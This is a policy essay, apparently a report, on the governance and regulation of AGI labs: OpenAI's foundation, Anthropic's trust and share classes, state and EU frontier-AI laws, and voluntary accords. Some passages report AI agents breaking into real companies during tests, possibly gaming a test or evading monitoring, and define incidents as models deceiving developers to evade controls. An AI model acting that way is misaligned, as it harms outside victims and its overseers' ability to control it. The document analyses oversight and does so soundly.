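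Fear of lawsuits is also weakest when labs work with unreleased models, which is where AGI labs differ most from narrow developers. Customers can sue over a product and regulators can investigate it, but few outsiders see what a lab does with an unreleased model. Unreleased models can still create legal claims, as when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test. But warning signs appeared for several weeks before that break-in, when there was no victim to complain.

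### Who overrules whom?

Most of Google's known interventions at DeepMind have increased its control over the lab or made the lab more commercial. Google rejected the independent board, merged the lab with Google Brain to speed up progress, and signed the Pentagon contract over its researchers' objections. No public record clearly shows Alphabet stopping DeepMind from releasing a model that the lab itself thought was safe.

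This record may be misleading, because a parent company that stopped a dangerous release would have little reason to announce it, whereas staff who lose an argument about weapons may resign in public. Google's managers do sometimes restrain enthusiastic engineers, as they did when the company refused to release its early chatbot. Some lab leaders may also need restraining, since scientists are not necessarily more careful than executives.

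But a parent can only act as a check if it has different incentives from the lab and enough information to judge what the lab is doing. Alphabet wants Gemini to succeed as much as DeepMind does, and learns most of what it knows about the model's risks from the people building it. Musk has the same incentives at xAI and SpaceX. OpenAI's own executives decided on its July 2026 pause, the clearest case of an AGI lab slowing down over safety. Since Hassabis moved aside, the head of Google DeepMind would need Pichai's approval for a long pause, and Pichai must also answer to Google's customers and Alphabet's shareholders.

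## Can an AGI lab's own charter and board hold it back?

After selling their company to Google, DeepMind's founders wanted an independent board, but Google refused. OpenAI and Anthropic had no parent company, so their founders could build limits on investors' power into the companies' structure. Both companies have since rewritten those limits, usually when they needed money.

### What directors normally owe shareholders

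Shareholders in an ordinary American company elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for neglecting their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, all of this pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

Directors still have plenty of freedom, because courts rarely second-guess a careful and honest business decision. A board could delay a dangerous model on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the company, but its legal position is weaker if it openly puts the public ahead of its shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's founders had adopted partly to protect the site's public-service culture. The court did not accept that culture as a goal separate from shareholder value.

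A public benefit corporation removes much of this legal risk, because its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by the company's AI can't sue on that basis. This structure therefore lets directors put safety first but gives them little reason to, which is why both labs added other arrangements.

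### OpenAI's cap on profits

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. Donations covered only a small part of the cost of the computers it wanted, so in 2019 it created a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investment. Investors agreed that OpenAI's charter came before their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

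According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap on investor returns was meant to keep the company from chasing unlimited profit and "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Suppose a cautious release would certainly earn investors 100 times their money, while a hasty one has an 80% chance of earning 1,000 times and a 20% chance of ruining everyone. Without a cap, the hasty release has an expected return of 800 times, against 100 for the cautious one. If returns are capped at 100 times, the hasty release's expected return falls to 80, so even a selfish investor would prefer the cautious one.

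The cap changes incentives only when profits are enormous. Below it, OpenAI's investors wanted what investors want anywhere.

### The board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No investor had the power to stop them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of these employees owned stakes in OpenAI that they were about to sell in a deal valuing it at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

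The episode is weak evidence that a non-profit board can't control a rich AI company. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. We don't know how many employees would have threatened to leave if the board had shown them evidence of a dangerous model.

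The crisis did show that legal control gives a board little power when the people who can run the company are ready to go elsewhere. The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### The foundation and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, have a duty to protect charitable assets. After talks with both, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

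OpenAI's restructuring on October 28, 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rose enough. It appoints and can remove all the company's directors.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. Under Delaware's terms, the chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance. California agreed to similar terms, and OpenAI promised to stay in the state.

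Delaware's most important condition is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions. They can't weigh shareholders' profits against it, as directors of a public benefit corporation normally would. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Delaware's condition is more binding than that word was, though removing the word looks bad.

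The foundation has weaknesses as a check on the company. When it took its new form, all its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have been checking their own decisions. Delaware gave it a year to have at least two directors who weren't on that board. The foundation also held OpenAI shares worth about $130 billion at the time, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost it $13 billion that it could have spent on charity.

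The committee's clearest power also applies late, when a model is ready for release. Its general power to require safety measures might cover an unreleased model, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, but the terms are much less explicit about stopping a training run or a test.

### The pledge to help a safer rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

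That is a late trigger, equivalent to a chance of about 29% a year, so a rival with a one-in-four chance of succeeding each year wouldn't qualify. It also depends on several judgments by OpenAI about its own competitor, including whether the rival shares its values. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, writes of the labs' chief executives that "each thinks he's the safe pair of hands". If that is right, none of them is likely to decide that a competitor should build AGI instead. If OpenAI has already reached AGI, as Brockman believes, no rival can get there first.

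The charter names nobody who could enforce the pledge. The 2019 agreements stopped investors from complaining if OpenAI followed its charter, but gave no outsider the right to make it do so. An attorney general could perhaps argue that the pledge was part of the charity's purpose. A court would then have to enforce a trigger that the charter only calls "typical" and agreements that nobody had written.

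OpenAI may have come closest to acting on its pledge to help a safer rival during the 2023 crisis, when its directors reportedly asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic. He declined. A rival would have to accept OpenAI's help, and even then competition law might prevent it.

According to Euronews (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise to step aside. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This is a real argument against handing everything to one project, however careful. But the pledge rested on the opposite reasoning, that a race between several projects would leave too little time for safety. OpenAI kept the 2018 charter, including the pledge, on its website after publishing the new principles.

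### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted most of the board to answer to people who wouldn't profit from the company. In 2023 they gave a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The shares entitled the trust to elect one of the five directors at first and a majority later. The trust can also remove the directors it elects.

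Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. The trustees can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. If the trustees neglect that purpose, Anthropic can enforce it, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public can't enforce it, although the trust exists partly to protect them.

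The trust's majority on the board has been fragile. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, but another director, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats by October, and Amodei could break ties as chief executive. The trust was therefore entitled to a majority but lacked one for much of 2026, including the summer when Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies.

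### The founders' share

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It priced them at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026). The company received about $78.8 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's shares into five classes.

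| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

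The founders' share decides almost everything shareholders vote on, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company and have pledged to give most of that away, but they will keep their 50.1% of the vote. If most of them can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

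The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect three, but under the filing, different rules apply to one of the trust's four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this "designated" seat and let employees decide by vote. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Without the designated seat, the trust and the founders have three directors each.

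Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on the committee but exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote in such a dispute, which at least makes the outcome more orderly. They might well side with the trust if they feared a model was unsafe, since many AI workers publicly supported preparations for a slowdown in 2026. But many presumably own shares, so a long pause would cost them money.

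Anthropic can also amend the trust's powers, although the trust's share has no expiry date. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, but Anthropic didn't publish the figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

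The founders' share changes that argument. If the override still exists and counts general votes, outside investors can't reach a majority against the founders, let alone a large one. That would make the trust safer from those investors than its early critics feared, but more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to oversee.

### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking every lab the same three questions: who inside can say no, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They think a proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping power that somebody has used or tested.

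At OpenAI, Kolter's committee can halt a release, but we would also need to know how many decisions it has changed to judge how well it restrains the company. Anthropic's trustees would need more steps to stop a release. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the IPO filing described in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive.

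Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions. But the terms Anthropic published in 2023 give the trust only advance notice of some of them, so the trustees have time to object but no veto. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of such a decision, and assumes the trust would act through its directors.

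The trustees' expertise has also changed. One of the original five was Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The four who held seats in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance skill may be enough for choosing directors, and people from outside the industry have fewer ties to rival labs. But to judge whether a model is safe, the trustees would need advice from people who don't work for Anthropic.

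Outside the companies, the attorneys general have the most authority over OpenAI, but they supervise a charity's duties and would usually have to go to court. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no lab that had named an outsider who could stop anything. Anthropic compares the evaluators it has invited inside to bank supervisors, but a bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. Anthropic has promised its evaluators useful access but not the power to give orders.

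Neither structure is well suited to overseeing AI that speeds up its own development. A board that meets quarterly can discuss a generation of models at four meetings if it takes 12 months to build, but at only one if it takes three months. The trustees or foundation behind the board would have even less time to react.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it, and he concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of "review debt", which builds up when a lab starts its next model before resolving the problems it found in the last one. They want each lab to publish a rule in advance stating which checks it must finish before taking the next step. A board could enforce such a rule much more easily than it could decide in a single meeting whether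 to stop.

### What these structures have stopped

OpenAI's non-profit status has had at least one success. Without it, the attorneys general would have had little basis for resisting the plan to end the non-profit's control. But that success protected the structure itself rather than stopping a dangerous model. Altman's dismissal, which lasted five days, wasn't about a dangerous model either.

The clearest safety decisions, including OpenAI's pause in July 2026, have come from management. Herbst reports that in October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught dangerous behaviour. The company announced this in a research post, with no indication that the trust or the board had ordered it.

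Defenders of these structures can reply that nobody should expect a trust to intervene often. Anthropic designed its trust for extreme events and said in 2023 that it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others. Morley and colleagues call it a "modest experiment". A board can also have an effect without using its powers if executives drop a reckless plan because they expect directors to object, though outsiders would rarely hear about it.

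A stronger defence is that the structures protect leaders who want to be careful. Anthropic's shareholders can't replace the founders for delaying a profitable model, and its public benefit status makes it harder to sue over the delay. But the structures equally protect leaders who become less careful. Investors can also pressure a company without having votes. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking for patience. By Mowshowitz's figures, it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its cash before the listing and the money it has just raised total about $236 billion, so most of the rest will have to come from customers or new investors.

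Powers that nobody has tried can also fail when they are needed. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and used much of it, but never its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. OpenAI and Anthropic could test their own safeguards before a crisis by holding drills with independent observers, in which Kolter's committee at OpenAI halts a release or Anthropic's trustees replace a director. They could then publish how long each decision took to take effect.

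## Which rules bind AGI labs but not narrow developers?

The AI laws that bind the leading labs apply mostly according to how large and general a model is, and in the United States also according to its developer's revenue. None of the main American or European AI laws applies to a company because it wants to build AGI. These laws don't cover most narrow developers, though many of those developers have to meet stricter rules before they can sell a product.

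### Who counts as a frontier developer

California passed the first of three similar state laws in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one that is trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer using 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass the threshold in about 29 days.

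Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The original would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version she signed in March 2026 has no such ban and, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

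Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require yearly outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds as the other states' laws.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can classify smaller models as systemic risks based on their abilities or number of users.

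These tests separate general developers from narrow ones, but not AGI labs from other general developers. Mistral's chief executive dismisses talk of AGI, yet Epoch AI estimates that the company has trained a model above the EU threshold. A narrow biology model would probably fall outside the state laws at any size, because it isn't designed for general output. The laws therefore do little about the biology tools that RAND rated "Red".

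### When a parent's revenue counts

All three state laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company or person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

Suppose two labs each train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn $50 million a year. One is independent, and the other belongs to a corporation with $300 billion in revenue. Because of its parent's revenue, and regardless of which lab is more dangerous, only the second has to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of using its model internally and, in Illinois, pay for an audit.

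Safe Superintelligence set out to build superintelligence before selling anything. A lab with no parent company that did this would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, even if it trained an extremely powerful model. A large investor's stake, such as Alphabet's in Discovery Loop, would change that only if it gave the investor control of the lab.

The lighter duties are also hard to enforce. Every frontier developer has to report critical incidents, publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller lab that hid an incident would break SB 53 without facing a fine under it.

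From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also require large frontier developers to disclose their owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must list only those with 50% or more. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company, so they might not appear on its list, even though their special share gives them 50.1% of general votes.

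### What large developers have to do

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Revenue for full duties | Above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same | No threshold |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
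| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duty under the state laws is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Until now, as Stelling and colleagues found, companies often changed their frameworks without giving reasons.

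California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the day they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and published one 22 days later, which would now break that rule. Calling the release experimental would help only if Google could show that it gave outsiders the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which is hard to argue when the model was offered to every free user.

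But each company decides what its framework promises, and none of the state laws sets a level of risk at which a developer has to stop. Because California can fine a company for breaking a strict promise, companies have a reason to keep looser phrases such as "may consider" in their frameworks.

The most useful rule for unreleased models, in both California and New York, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it. The public doesn't see these summaries.

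Illinois also requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers whether the company has followed the law's rules, including those about its framework, but doesn't have to establish whether the company's models are safe.

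The EU's rules are more direct than the state laws. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, including through deliberate attacks, and then assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The state laws give officials no comparable power. But the EU rules mainly cover models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not apply to an internal one like OpenAI's research model.

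### What counts as an incident

The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

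The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and no public evidence suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the clause on deception could plausibly cover the break-in. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than escape OpenAI's monitoring. So it can be unclear whether a developer has to tell the state even when its AI agents have broken into several real companies.

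Outsiders can't use California's public records law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports. The state will publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in January 2027.

The EU has a lower threshold for a serious incident, which can include serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum cost. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to send first reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

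### Penalties and whistleblowers

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's highest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's highest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit might worry a large American lab more than the state fine would. A prosecutor could sue over several violations at once, but would first have to learn about them, which may depend on an employee reporting them.

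SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. If the company punishes them, they can sue. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share those reports with directors every quarter.

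This part of the law may not protect a researcher who trains models but has no safety duties. It also doesn't protect someone who takes concerns straight to the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. However, California's general employment law protects other workers who report violations to the authorities.

Illinois has similar protections for safety staff. New York's AI law has none, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act breaches.

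### Where narrow products face stricter rules

| Product | Before release | If it proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans, US | Usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA can seek or order a recall |
| Driver-assistance system, US | Carmaker certifies that the car meets federal standards | Regulator can order a recall |
| Driverless taxi, California | Needs state permits | State can suspend the permits |
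| Companion chatbot, California | No approval | Injured users can sue |
| Frontier model, California | Developer publishes a report | Attorney general can seek a fine for breaking SB 53 |

Most medical AI products get FDA clearance by showing that they are about as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. This isn't always demanding, but the maker has to submit evidence and wait for a decision. The FDA can also approve a plan for later updates, so a company doesn't have to apply again each time it retrains its software. No American law requires OpenAI to get government permission before it releases a model.

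Medical-device law can be stricter for a narrow product than for a general one, because it takes account of the maker's stated purpose. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A start-up that sells a program for spotting tumours in scans therefore needs clearance, while a general chatbot that can discuss the same scans may not, provided its developer doesn't market it for diagnosis.

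Regulators can control a product without approving it first, as they do with cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but they must tell the regulator within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect, and they must fix it for free. California is stricter about driverless cars. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian who had been knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. An official with the same power over frontier models could have stopped a lab from testing its agents, but SB 53 creates no such official.

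California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on the same day as SB 53. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, whereas only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. SB 243 applies based on what a chatbot does for its users, so it can cover a general assistant that people treat as a companion.

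Other rules cover decisions about people's lives. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one on automated decisions. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, companies will have to tell people when software materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans, and explain decisions that go against them.

The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems will require developers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers will have to assess whether a system complies before putting it on the market, and for some products an outside body will have to check. EU legislators have postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety law. The EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models came into force more than two years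 before the rules for many narrow products will.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, so DeepMind's parent made the promise on its behalf. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have AGI units, didn't sign.

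Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and hire an independent auditor to check whether they work. Each company will also set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The accord could add such a committee to boards that lack one, and its audits could begin before those in Illinois.

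The standards in the accord that Trump and major AI executives signed are voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). A company wouldn't break the law by hiring a lenient auditor, or none. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Amodei, standing with him, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

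State law could give the accord some indirect force. California could fine a large developer for falsely claiming that an auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk, but not just for leaving the accord.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight and are modeling the authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

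FINRA works because the law supports it. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, a federal agency supervises its rules, and FINRA can fine people or bar them from the industry. The AI companies now plan to launch their new body without government oversight, and hope to do so by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A lab that broke the new body's rules could therefore resign and keep training.

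A competitor could also refuse to join. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stays out, the three founding companies will have to decide whether to keep rules that slow them down but not Meta. They could still agree on common tests and share information about dangerous failures, neither of which would require power over anyone.

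### The Paris Call

According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate".

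The Paris Call has no deadlines and no shared limit on acceptable risk, so each signatory can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate. Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did the United States or China, where most of the leading labs are based.

### Congress

Congress hasn't passed an equivalent of the state laws. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would require developers to put their models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. This is much closer to how the FDA treats medical software than the state laws are. Neither the bill nor a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence has become law.

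In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. California and New York can also let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as their own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires outside audits.

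## Should regulation depend on the aim, the company, the model or the use?

If Congress replaces the state laws with a federal one, it will have to decide what the new law covers. The law could apply to organisations that say they are building AGI, to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI, to models above a certain size, or to particular uses such as hiring and diagnosis. Whether the state laws apply depends on both the model and its developer's revenue.

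A law's trigger, the test that decides which developers it covers, is separate from what the law requires of them. For example, a law might cover a lab because the lab trained one very large model, and then require it to secure every computer it owns.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which general-purpose models to examine more closely. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model. The test results, more than the amount of compute, would then determine which safeguards the model needed.

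Compute has practical advantages as a basis for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Using a lot of compute is expensive, so the rules mostly don't apply to small firms. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model, because models make fewer errors as compute grows, in a regular pattern called a scaling law.

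Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder one to its risks. They expect other laws to deal with some dangerous small models. Testing a model's abilities directly would be more accurate, but it is harder and comes too late to be the first filter.

A threshold based on training ignores computing power spent after training, which gave OpenAI's o1 part of its ability. OpenAI released o1 in autumn 2024, at about the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI bill with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its answers improved when it had more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at maths and coding, although its training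 almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its R1 reasoning model. One of the resulting models beat o1-mini on several maths and coding tests. Its training probably took less compute than even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, including what Alibaba had used to train the model DeepSeek started from. A compute threshold at least covers the large model when its maker does the distilling, but it may cover neither an outsider who does so nor the outsider's model.

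Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect arguments about whether the total should include failed training runs or the compute used to generate training examples, and whether a more efficient successor designed by a covered model should count too.

Most of these arguments matter less than they seem to for a lab at the frontier. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, counting 20% more compute would bring a developer over the threshold only about seven weeks sooner. But a company that wanted to stay just below the threshold could exploit the same ambiguities for years.

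Whether to count the compute used in later training matters more. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that training after the initial run took 10% to 20% of the total, and they expected that share to grow. California counts it, which seems the better choice now that labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

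A fixed threshold also covers more companies as chips get cheaper. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. Legislators could raise the threshold to compensate, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they produce a more capable model with the same compute.

### Research spending as a trigger

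Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a set amount. They intend to cover the five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems, and would leave narrow systems to other laws. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as companies, in industries where risky products change quickly.

A threshold based on a company's spending is harder to avoid than one based on compute, because a lab that changes its methods still has to pay its researchers and rent its chips. A rule that applied to the company would have covered o1-mini simply because OpenAI made it. Spending also works better than revenue, which the state laws use, because a lab that sells nothing can still spend billions.

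The stronger argument for regulating the company is that the law could then require it to address dangers that aren't properties of any particular model. An employee who took a lab's secret ideas for training models more efficiently to a rival could help it build an equally capable model without copying the original. A saboteur on the staff could disable the systems that monitor AI agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules that can address both dangers.

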